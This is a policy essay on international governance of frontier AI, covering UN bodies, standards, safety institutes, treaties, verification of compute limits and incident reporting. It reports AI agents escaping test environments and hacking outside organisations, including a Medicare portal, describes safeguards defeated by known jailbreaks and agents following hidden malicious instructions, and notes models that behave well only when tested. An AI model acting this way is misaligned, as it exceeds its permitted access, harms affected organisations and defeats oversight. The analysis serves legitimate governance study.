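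The panel presented its preliminary first report in July 2026, and its first thematic brief followed in September. The panel cautioned that solid evidence about AI might reach governments too late for them to use it, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*. A commentary in the magazine Tech Policy Press argued that the report did not establish the panel's independence, which is a serious complaint because the panel has little to offer besides its credibility.

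The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and whose secretariat sits in the UK AI Security Institute, draws on much of the same literature. About 30 countries named advisers to the report, while the UN panel has a mandate from nearly the whole world, including many governments that were not invited to the Bletchley summit.

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. Stokel-Walker reported that it drew more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 other organisations. Nearly twice as many countries sent delegations as endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but attending does not commit a government to anything. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, run each session and write a summary. Governments do not negotiate a text or vote on rules. The next session is due in New York in 2027.

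Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped to create both bodies, told Stokel-Walker that governments can review the bodies' mandates only in 2027 or 2028. He thought a review might let them start on norms and principles. Until then, any member state can propose a resolution in the General Assembly, as the United States and China each did in 2024. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, suggested a narrower job for the UN that neither body has now. The UN would detect AI incidents and share information about them so that each country need not build its own system.

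Both bodies also lack influence over the few actors who could slow frontier development. The Pakistani digital rights lawyer Nighat Dad told Stokel-Walker that these actors are a handful of companies and the governments that host them. Anja Kaspersen of the engineering association IEEE thought a treaty before the 2027 session would be difficult.

### Standards and reporting

Technical standards have advanced faster than the political talks. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, issues recommendations that companies and countries may adopt or ignore. In March 2025 it adopted F.748.44, which its backers describe as the first international standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. In July 2026 the ITU hosted the launch of an initiative to turn the recommendation into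 a working test system, led by the state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Two new ITU groups will work on robots and on verifying the identity of AI agents. Their backers include Huawei, the French defence company Thales, and the French and Korean governments, according to Stokel-Walker.

A voluntary standard can gain force through trade rules and commercial incentives. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. A country that writes F.748.44 into its import rules would therefore have a stronger position in a trade dispute than one that invents its own test. Philippe Metzger, who heads the standards body the International Electrotechnical Commission, told the Geneva summit that standards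 also bring companies credibility, market access and easier finance. Because of these incentives, it matters who writes the test. Arnaud Taddei of the chipmaker Broadcom, who chairs an ITU group on cybersecurity, complained that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, while the Chinese have planned and organised for it.

Standards can also give a false impression of safety. ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023, sets requirements for how a company manages AI, and outside auditors can certify companies against it. But the certificate covers procedures, such as who is responsible for assessing risks, so a developer could earn it even if nobody had tested whether its model could help someone make biological weapons.

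In July the ITU also launched the AI for Good Global Commission, whose more than 40 members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE. The American and Chinese governments are absent, and so are academics and civil society groups, who objected in an open letter. The commission cannot make rules. Its job is to widen access and build trust, on the model of a broadband commission that the ITU and UNESCO founded in 2010. The share of the world's people who are offline has fallen from about 70 percent that year to a quarter, but it is hard to say how much the broadband commission contributed. Stokel-Walker takes the remaining quarter as a sign of the limits of such efforts.

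Rich countries do much of their work on AI through the OECD. Its 2019 AI principles are not binding. Since 2024 it has combined its AI work with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, proposed by Canada and France and launched in June 2020. The partnership includes the United States, the European Union, India and Brazil, but not China. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework for the G7's code of conduct for AI developers. Companies answer a common questionnaire about how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. This makes companies easier to compare, but nobody audits the answers.

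### The national institutes and their network

Governments have put nearly all their capacity to test frontier models into national institutes. No international body can match these institutes' engineers, computers and contacts at AI companies.

| Institute | Founded | Where it sits | Examples of its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | November 2023 | Science ministry | Tests of unreleased models; free testing software |
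| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Early 2024, as the AI Safety Institute | Commerce Department | Tests of unreleased models; evaluation of DeepSeek's models |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | State IT promotion agency | Guides to safety evaluation and to simulated attacks on models |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | Tests of models in several languages |
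| Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Industry ministry | Research funding |
| French institute, INESIA | January 2025 | Coordinates existing agencies | Evaluation research |

The institutes in this table do not license models, and they have needed the developer's agreement to access unreleased ones. In August 2024, for instance, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let the American institute test major models before and after release. That autumn the British and American institutes jointly tested the abilities of an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in biology, hacking and software development, and tried to get around its safeguards. Publicly known tricks defeated the safeguards in most cases. The institutes acknowledged that their time and resources had been limited. They could not have delayed the release.

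This was close to what an international inspection might look like, since testers from two governments studied one company's model and published a shared result, but the governments were allies and the testers were invited. When the American institute evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, it did not need permission, because DeepSeek publishes its weights. The institute found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their material. The result may well be right, but an agency of the US Commerce Department announced it during a technology race, so officials in Beijing had little reason to trust it. Abbott and Snidal's point about neutral staff applies here.

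Ten members formed an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Some, such as Kenya, had no institute at the time. The network's founding mission statement set out shared work on research, testing and guidance. The network has no treaty, and its members' own staff do the work. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The American institute had made a similar change six months earlier.

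The network's most useful output has been its joint tests, in which several institutes run the same evaluation and compare results. In the first, the British, American and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's openly available Llama 3.1 model and found that small differences in method changed the scores. This is a problem for any treaty that relies on test scores, because if even friendly laboratories get different scores by formatting the questions differently, rival governments will argue over which score counts. A second exercise tested two open models in ten languages. Safeguards worked somewhat less well in languages other than English, and the testers needed people to check the software that graded the answers.

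The network can make one country's AI test results meaningful to another, roughly as weights and measures offices do for trade. It cannot order a test, and its main exercises have used open models, which anyone can download.

China is not a member. In February 2025, Chinese institutions presented a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which links several universities and state research centres. It was created partly to give foreign institutes a Chinese partner to talk to.

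### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe (2024) adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024. The Council has 46 members, is separate from the European Union, and is best known for the European Court of Human Rights. The treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, opened for signature in Vilnius that September. States outside Europe may join, and Israel, Canada, Japan and the United States (under President Biden) have signed.

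The duties are general. Each party must make sure that public authorities use AI in ways that respect human rights, identify and reduce risks, and give people a way to challenge decisions that affect them. It must also address the risks from private companies, but it may choose how. The convention does not cover national defence or most research that has not led to a released system, and parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security.

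Only one provision of the convention comes close to a red line. It requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or a ban on uses of AI that the party considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could make this assessment, ban nothing and still comply.

The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. This had not happened by the start of 2026. In June 2025 the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) set out the terms on which the EU would ratify. The EU is a signatory but not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification would count towards the five but not the three. All 27 EU countries are member states, but the Commission wants the EU to join on their behalf, so the three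 would have to come from the other 19, which include Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

Once the convention is in force, its parties will meet in a Conference of the Parties, supported by the Council of Europe's existing secretariat. The conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within a year. It can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the text, propose amendments, hold public hearings and help parties settle disputes amicably. Each party must report to it within two years of joining, and periodically afterwards. The convention leaves the supervision of AI to bodies that each party sets up at home. The conference cannot inspect countries or companies, or penalize them for failing to comply.

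A treaty that starts small can still grow. The Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime, like its AI convention, needed five ratifications to enter into force, which it did in 2004. About 80 countries from several continents have since joined, and a committee of the parties writes guidance on applying the text to new techniques. However, police forces had a daily use for the cybercrime convention because it lets them request electronic evidence from one another. The AI convention offers its parties no comparable benefit.

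### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) called it the first of its kind. That is fair if "its kind" means an independent organisation with its own treaty, since the Global Partnership on AI is also intergovernmental but is part of the OECD. António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an AI governance initiative that President Xi Jinping launched in 2023.

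According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), WAICO aims to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a beneficial, safe and fair way. It will be based in Shanghai. Caixin Global (2026) noted that WAICO operates outside the UN system, although one of its stated priorities is to support the UN's role.

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by a European project that monitors Chinese standards, summarises the WAICO agreement. A Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council may admit observers and set up subsidiary bodies and working groups, and any state can join WAICO. Its work will concentrate on training, joint research, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and supporting the UN. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence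 Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), by a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, adds harmonising technical standards and supporting open-source software to these areas of work.

None of the functions in either account involves inspecting or penalising a member. The Council could probably create a working group on testing under its existing powers, but inspectors with a right to enter a company's premises would need the consent of the states concerned, starting with China, whose companies build more capable models than any other member's.

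The membership has grown since July. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed in Beijing on 31 July. SESEC listed 37 signatories: 16 in Asia, 13 in Africa, 5 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 3 in Europe. The total reached 38 by mid-August. The signatories include Russia, Indonesia, Brazil and South Africa, but The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* noted that the original 29 included no G7 or EU member.

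China was the first to ratify. On 9 November, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun presented the decision as a sign of commitment to setting up the organisation, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026). He said China would now push for WAICO to begin operating, with a focus on practical cooperation and training for countries of the Global South. Four months after the signing, the organisation was still being set up.

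Russia followed within days, when its government accepted the agreement by decree and told the foreign ministry to notify China, the Russian broadcaster Vesti (2026) reported on 18 November. The Russian business site Klerk.ru (2026) gave 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but it gave the same date for the decree. 26 November is more likely the decree's date, since a Russian decree can make Russia a party to a 38-country treaty but cannot bring the treaty into force. The date is therefore weak evidence that WAICO legally exists.

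European analysts disagree about how much WAICO will matter. A contributor to a discussion by the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS) considered China's bid for leadership more aspirational than effective so far, but thought that dismissing it would seriously harm Europe. The Business Times article argued that WAICO does not need formal authority to shape how the world uses AI. SESEC left open whether the open membership would lead to real pluralism or to the spread of Chinese standards.

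China could gain influence without a vote in the Council. A ministry might send its officials to Shanghai for training, adopt a free Chinese model through WAICO's matching service, and buy the tools that work with it. When it later needed a safety test, the Chinese-led ITU benchmark would be the familiar one. This route also offers poorer governments something they want now, whereas most Western-led bodies have offered them discussions about risks from models they cannot build.

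Many countries have not chosen between the camps. Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the testing network. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia are members of both WAICO and the Global Partnership, and Georgia signed both the WAICO agreement and the Council of Europe convention. This overlap could let methods and information pass from one group to the other, but it may be under threat. *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) reports that Washington was drafting a letter in August to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both.

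### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Outside the UN and the standards organisations, none of the bodies described so far includes both the United States and China. On 26 September 2026 the two governments announced their own dialogue on AI. They also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Business Times described the announcement as a pragmatic effort to put some limits on a technology race. It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November.

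American and Chinese officials already held a first government dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, but it ended without a joint statement and no second round followed. The agreement that humans would control nuclear launches came from a meeting between the two presidents six months later. An announcement is therefore weak evidence that regular meetings will take place.

An older incident channel, the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, suggests what might make this one last. The two countries signed it after years in which their warships had harassed and sometimes struck each other. It set rules of conduct and signals for ships, and required the two navies to exchange information about collisions and meet every year to review the past year's cases. The meetings continued through the worst periods of the 1980s. Naval officers ran them with little publicity, and neither side wanted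 a collision to start a war.

The American experience with China has been worse. After an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter jet in April 2001, Chinese officials did not return the American ambassador's calls for hours. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart. The hotline worked on both occasions, but Chinese leaders chose not to use it. A yearly meeting of the same technical officials would probably help more than another hotline, because they would know each other before a crisis.

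Governments can also be slower to learn of AI incidents than naval ones, because a navy knows where its ships are, while the first people to notice that a model has escaped or attacked something usually work for a company. In July, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached Hugging Face, another private company. Had it reached a Chinese state laboratory instead, officials in Washington could have warned Beijing only after OpenAI told them. The channel therefore depends on domestic rules that make companies report quickly. The government receiving a warning would also have to decide whether to believe it, since a state could use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident.

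Within those limits, a channel could be valuable. Both countries gain if an accident is not mistaken for an attack, so this is a coordination problem that needs little enforcement. But the channel cannot show whether either country is secretly breaking a limit on capabilities.

### Functions by body

| Body | Assess evidence | Set standards | Test models | Inspect | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
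| UN scientific panel | Yes, from existing research | No | No | No | No |
| Global Dialogue | Discusses it | No | No | No | No |
| ITU | Some | Yes, voluntary | Test system in development | No | No |
| OECD and Global Partnership | Yes | Yes, non-binding | No | No | No |
| International Network | Shares research | Shares testing methods | Yes, through national institutes | No | No |
| Council of Europe convention, once in force | Reviews members' reports | General legal duties; may recommend | No | No | No |
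| WAICO, once operating | Joint research planned | Harmonisation planned | Not among its listed functions | Not among its listed functions | Not among its listed functions |
| US-China dialogue | Exchange about incidents | No | No | No | No |

The last two columns contain no "yes". The EU's AI Office can demand information from developers and fine them, but only for models on the European market. Elsewhere, any inspection or punishment of developers is left to national governments.

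Testing appears in the table, but the international network relies entirely on its members' institutes, so no international staff could examine a model on behalf of countries that distrust one another. There is also no global body that can require reports of serious incidents.

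## How an oversight agency would check compliance

No international body can inspect an AI developer, but in September 2026 a group of governments asked UN members to consider creating one that might be able to. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the call on 21 September, while leaders were in New York for the UN General Assembly. It followed a summer of incidents. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations during testing.

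### The Norwegian and Finnish call

The text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three demands:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
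- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that can set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, Anews reported, but the wording allows for something much weaker. IAEA inspectors do the verifying themselves, while an institution that "enables" verification might only write test methods for national institutes to use. It could convene states, but their governments could still decide to do nothing. Testing becomes mandatory only when a law requires it, yet the leaders addressed their first demand to companies and did not promise to pass such laws.

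Hindustan Times (2026) noted that the call creates no agency, technical thresholds or global testing regime. Malcolm Langford, a law professor at the University of Oslo, described it as a promise to want to make rules (Eriksen, 2026, *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*). Matthias Spielkamp of the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch objected that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. He wanted the European Union and the United States to enforce their existing laws, including those against computer intrusion, and to hold developers liable (cash.ch, *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). Governments could do both, since enforcing existing laws does not delay negotiations.

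The first 22 signatories were leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. Nine more countries joined by late October, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*, and the total had reached 32 states by 20 November. The United States and China had not signed as of October. Britain, France, Japan and India were also missing from the list the day after the launch, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

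Most frontier AI companies are therefore under the jurisdiction of governments that have not signed. The signatories still have some leverage because they include the Netherlands, home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

### Two designs for an agency

Two other proposals describe the institution in more detail, but neither includes a plan for inspections. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested that the UN explore a framework convention on AI safeguards, with an institution for common technical standards (The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026)). The Canadian think tank CIGI had also proposed a convention, arguing that governments may be unable to protect their citizens from AI risks unless they cooperate (*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*).

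*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the most detailed plan and includes a full draft treaty. Gabriel Accascina, a former director at the UN Development Programme, wants the UN to begin with only a small unit that tests models.

| | Norwegian and Finnish call | MIRI's draft treaty | Accascina's UN unit |
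|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Frontier models | Large training runs, advanced chips, and research that leads towards superintelligence | Frontier models whose developers agree to take part |
| Who is in charge | UN members would decide | A council of the United States and China, which may admit others | The UN |
| Powers | Set standards, enable verification, convene states | Approve or forbid training runs, monitor chips, restrict research, impose sanctions, disrupt forbidden projects | Test the models that companies submit |
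| Trigger | Capability thresholds, not yet defined | 10^22 and 10^24 operations of training compute | A company's invitation before release |

Under MIRI's proposed treaty, nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Member states would find existing chips, track new ones and monitor how owners use them. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. The treaty is meant to last until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe, which could take decades.

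A limit on training compute applies before a model exists, so it avoids the main problem with test scores, which is that a model may behave well only because it is being tested. But the limit Scher and colleagues propose is very strict. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4×10^24 operations to train, so the treaty would ban training even a model of that size. They chose a low limit because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities. Someone who thinks the danger is less severe would reasonably object that the limit sacrifices a great deal. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the treaty does not exist, and propose to build up to it in stages, starting with transparency.

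The treaty also lets the United States and China verify each other's compliance independently, so neither would have to rely on an international staff. Other countries would submit to inspection but have less say in the rules, which could create the kind of resentment the FATF has drawn.

The British and American institutes already test unreleased models by agreement with the developers, and Accascina asks why the other 191 UN members should not get the same assurance. He proposes a unit that would use assets the UN already has, such as its International Computing Centre, and invite companies to extend their existing agreements to it. The unit could start soon without a treaty, although someone would have to pay for engineers who can test frontier models. But a company could withdraw when it expected a bad result.

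### How nuclear safeguards work

Both Støre and Accascina use the IAEA as a precedent. Its routine checks follow four steps.

1. **Declaration.** A state reports all its nuclear material and the design of the facilities that handle it. It keeps accounts of what each facility receives, ships and holds.
2. **Accounting.** Inspectors count, weigh and measure the material and compare the result with the accounts. If a plant started the year with 100 kilograms, received 50 and shipped 40, it should have 110. If inspectors find only 104, the plant has to explain the missing six. Seals and cameras show whether anyone moved material between visits.
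3. **Sampling.** Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and send them to laboratories, which look for particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. Enrichment leaves such particles behind, and their composition can expose work that the state never declared.
4. **Finding.** The director general reports to the agency's board of 35 states. The board decides whether the state has broken its obligations and can refer it to the UN Security Council.

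Nuclear material accounting is never exact. A large plant that separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year, with a measurement error of 1 percent, could lose track of 80 kilograms, ten times the IAEA's "significant quantity", without it being apparent from the accounts. This is one reason inspectors use cameras, seals and samples as well as scales.

Iran shows how the steps work together and how long they can take. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret enrichment site at Natanz. In 2003 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium there and at a workshop in Tehran, where Iran had at first refused to let them take samples and had altered the building before they got in. Iran attributed the particles to contaminated parts bought abroad, and later evidence supported this for much of the material. But Iran also had to admit to undeclared enrichment work. The board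 found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported the case to the Security Council in February 2006. Sampling was decisive, but inspectors needed an outsider's tip to know where to sample.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The four steps can be applied to AI, but some fit much better than others.

| Safeguards step | Closest equivalent for AI | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
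| Declaration | States register advanced chips and large data centres, and developers report planned training runs | Well for chips and buildings, poorly for models |
| Accounting | Inspectors count chips by serial number, and compare logs of computing work with electricity use | Well for the number of chips, less well for what the chips were doing |
| Sampling | Inspectors test models, interview staff, and study power use and satellite images | Poorly, because training leaves no dust |
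| Finding | An agency reports to a board of states | Well in principle, but no such board exists |

The biggest difference between AI models and nuclear material is that models can be copied. Nuclear accounting works because stolen material leaves a gap in a plant's inventory. If someone copies a model's weights, the original stays in place and the accounts still balance. The copy might fit on a few disk drives and could reach another continent over the internet in hours. Safeguards for models therefore have to work before training, while chips are still needed to make the model, or rely on the developer's security.

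An inspector could confirm that a company released the same model the testers examined by comparing short codes that software computes from each file of weights. The code changes if anyone alters a single weight. But the same weights can become more capable when the company adds tools or better instructions, and the code would stay the same.

The chips that train a frontier model also answer customers' questions and run scientific simulations, and an owner can switch between these tasks in minutes. Inspectors would therefore have to establish what a chip is computing, which companies have good commercial reasons to keep private. A training run might last three months, so a yearly visit could miss one completely unless the agency had continuous monitoring or logs that the owner could not alter.

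The comparison with the IAEA also fails politically. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges only states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States, Russia and China, choose which civilian sites to offer for inspection. Accascina's history leaves this out, though he notes that agreement between Washington and Moscow seemed impossible in 1953, four years before the IAEA began. In AI, the United States and China most need checking, and an agency that copied the IAEA's rules could end up inspecting every country except those two.

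### The chips needed for one large training run

Large training runs are hard to hide because they need so many chips. Suppose an agreement requires approval for runs of 10^27 operations, about twice the estimated compute used to train xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. If a run lasts 90 days and each chip completes 4×10^14 useful operations per second, it needs about 320,000 chips. An H100 can in theory do about 10^15 operations per second, but training typically achieves well under half of that.

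- Ninety days is 90 × 86,400 seconds, or about 7.8×10^6 seconds.
- One chip completes 4×10^14 × 7.8×10^6, or about 3.1×10^21 operations.
- The run needs 10^27 ÷ 3.1×10^21, or about 320,000 chips.

At the price in MIRI's example, these chips would cost about $10 billion. If each one needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the run would draw around 450 megawatts, about half the output of a large nuclear reactor. The owner would have to place a very large order with one of the few companies that design such chips, and would need a grid connection or a power plant. Suppliers and utilities would each know about part of the project, and satellite images would show part of it. Newer chips four times as fast would cut the number needed to 80,000, but the site would still need more than 100 megawatts.

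This visibility fades over time because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continues, training a model with that capability will become much easier to hide.

| Years from now | Operations for the same capability | Chips for a 90-day run |
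|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1×10^27 | 320,000 |
| 1 | 3×10^26 | 107,000 |
| 3 | 4×10^25 | 12,000 |
| 5 | 4×10^24 | 1,300 |

After three years, 12,000 chips would draw about 17 megawatts, an ordinary amount for a data centre. A limit fixed at 10^27 would then allow models far more capable than those governments had in mind when they set it. The agency could lower the limit by a factor of three each year, but it would have to monitor many more sites, most of them harmless. Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold on its own, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

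The most controversial part of MIRI's treaty is its restrictions on research, which are meant to stop improvements that would undermine its limit on computation. If the number of operations needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, a capability that takes 10^27 operations today would take 10^24 in a little over six years, and the limit would no longer prevent it. Checking a ban on publishing or pursuing certain ideas is much harder than counting chips, and the ban would restrict scientists who have no wish to build superintelligence.

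The same arithmetic helps explain the treaty's 16-chip rule. Sixteen chips at 4×10^14 operations per second would take nearly five years to reach 10^24 operations, so a small group could not realistically cross the upper limit outside a monitored facility. The same chips would pass 10^22 in about 18 days, however, so compliance with the lower limit would depend on people asking for approval.

Developers can also divide a training run among several sites. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model of ten billion parameters on computers spread over three continents, using methods that need far less communication between sites. The model was far smaller than frontier models, and slower links still make training less efficient. Dividing a run also does not reduce the total number of chips it needs, so a chip registry, which would count chips wherever they were, would be more robust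 than satellite images of large buildings.

### Six proposed checks

The most thorough review of verification methods is probably *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. They found that states could eventually use six largely independent approaches, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and checks that rely on people. An agreement could survive the failure of one or two of these approaches. But they also found that many of the technologies still had to be built or tested against determined opponents.

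| Check | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Feasible now for new chips; no international registry exists | Chips already sold or smuggled |
| Reports of large training runs | In use in the European Union | Relies on developers' honesty |
| On-site inspection | Feasible now for counting chips, but not for confirming what they compute | Exposes commercial and military secrets |
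| Independent evaluators | In use, by agreement with developers | Developers control access |
| Whistleblower channels | In use in the European Union and California | Depends on someone knowing and daring to speak |
| Hardware-based reporting | Early software for location; reporting of workloads still in research | Tampering, and owners' fear of spying |

**Chip registries** would be easiest to apply to new chips, because a few factories, most importantly those of TSMC in Taiwan, make nearly all advanced AI chips. Each chip could be registered when it leaves the factory, and its owner could report every sale. Chips sold before the registry starts would be harder to track. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, despite American export controls. The range is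 wide because little is known about where chips end up. Even the low figure is about 30 times the number of chips needed for a 90-day run at MIRI's upper limit.

**Reporting of training runs** is already law in the European Union. Under the AI Act, a developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model's training will reach, or has reached, 10^25 operations. The United States briefly required reports at 10^26 under a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Reports help an agency decide where to look, but only inspections or chip records could expose a developer who reported nothing. The parties would also have to agree on which computation counts toward a threshold, because much of a model's ability now comes from further training after the main run and from longer reasoning when people use it.

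**On-site inspection** works well for finding missing chips, because inspectors can check a random sample. If a state has declared 100,000 chips at a site and secretly moved 1 percent of them elsewhere, inspectors who ask to see 300 chips, picked at random by serial number, have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one missing. Inspectors would find it much harder to tell whether the chips they see are training a forbidden model. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to the chips at first. Neither American companies nor the Chinese government would welcome giving foreign inspectors that access.

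Independent evaluators already work with developers, on terms the developers accept. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit of one system over a limited time to continuous checks that remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Current practice is near the lowest level, and a treaty between rivals would need something close to the fourth.

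**Whistleblower channels** cost little and can reveal things that satellite monitoring and serial number checks would miss. The European Union's AI Office opened one in November 2025, and Californian law protects employees of frontier developers who report serious dangers. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they want to restrict, so inspectors could interview many of them. But exposure can be slow. Defectors revealed the Soviet germ weapons programme only after about 17 years. Whistleblowers in authoritarian countries also take much greater risks, so this check would be more effective in the United States than in China. As AI systems do more of the research, fewer employees will know about any given project.

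**Hardware-based reporting** would let inspectors learn from a chip itself where it is or what kind of work it does. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location. Methods for proving what a chip has computed are less developed. Scher and colleagues describe such remote checks as at an early stage and probably possible to circumvent if inspectors do not know where the chips are. Owners may also refuse to allow this reporting. In July 2025 the Chinese authorities summoned Nvidia over suspicions that one of its chips contained a way to track it or shut it down remotely, which Nvidia denied. A treaty might require a similar device, and Beijing would have to believe that it reported only what the treaty allowed.

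Developers seem to agree that the tools are not ready. In July 2026, prominent people from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind signed a statement asking the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development, in case this became necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Governments could begin with the checks that need no new technology while engineers work on the rest.

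### What mandatory incident reporting would change

Incident reporting is one of the easiest checks to start, because the developer usually has the information already. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine.

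Existing rules might not have required a faster warning. California law requires large developers to tell state officials about critical safety incidents within 15 days, but it covers a loss of control over a model mainly when someone dies or is injured, so this breach would probably not have counted. The European Union's code of practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but the reports go to officials in Brussels. Neither rule clearly gives Australia, whose system the agent entered, a right to be told.

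An international rule could fill that gap. It could, for example, give a developer 72 hours after discovering a breach to notify its own government and the government of the country affected. The developer's government would then send a summary to an international office, which would circulate the technical details to all members, removing names where necessary.

| | What happened | Under a 72-hour rule |
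|---|---|---|
| When Australia learns of the breach | September | Within three days of OpenAI's discovery |
| What Australia can do | Investigate an old intrusion | Save records, close the gap, check whether anyone's data leaked |
| What other governments learn | Nothing through an official channel | That agents have entered a health portal, and how |
| What an agency can compare | Companies' own announcements | Reports from several developers in a common format |

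The last row may be the most important. An office that had received reports of this breach, the one at Hugging Face a month later and the incidents at Anthropic and Meta could have noticed that agents from several companies were leaving their test environments, and could have warned others while it was still happening. Reporting might also take longer than three days, because the deadline would start only when the developer noticed the breach. If OpenAI did not discover the June breach until much later, mandatory reporting would have saved less time. A rule would therefore need to require developers to monitor their agents as well as report incidents.

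Nuclear safety offers a precedent for quick agreement on reporting incidents. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union acknowledged the accident only after a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. Governments adopted a convention on early notification that September, and it entered into force in October. They moved quickly because each wanted to know about radiation drifting towards its territory, and the duty to report was a light one. Governments have the same interest in learning about AI incidents that cross borders, though a report about an AI agent can reveal more about a company's products than a report about a radiation leak reveals about a reactor.

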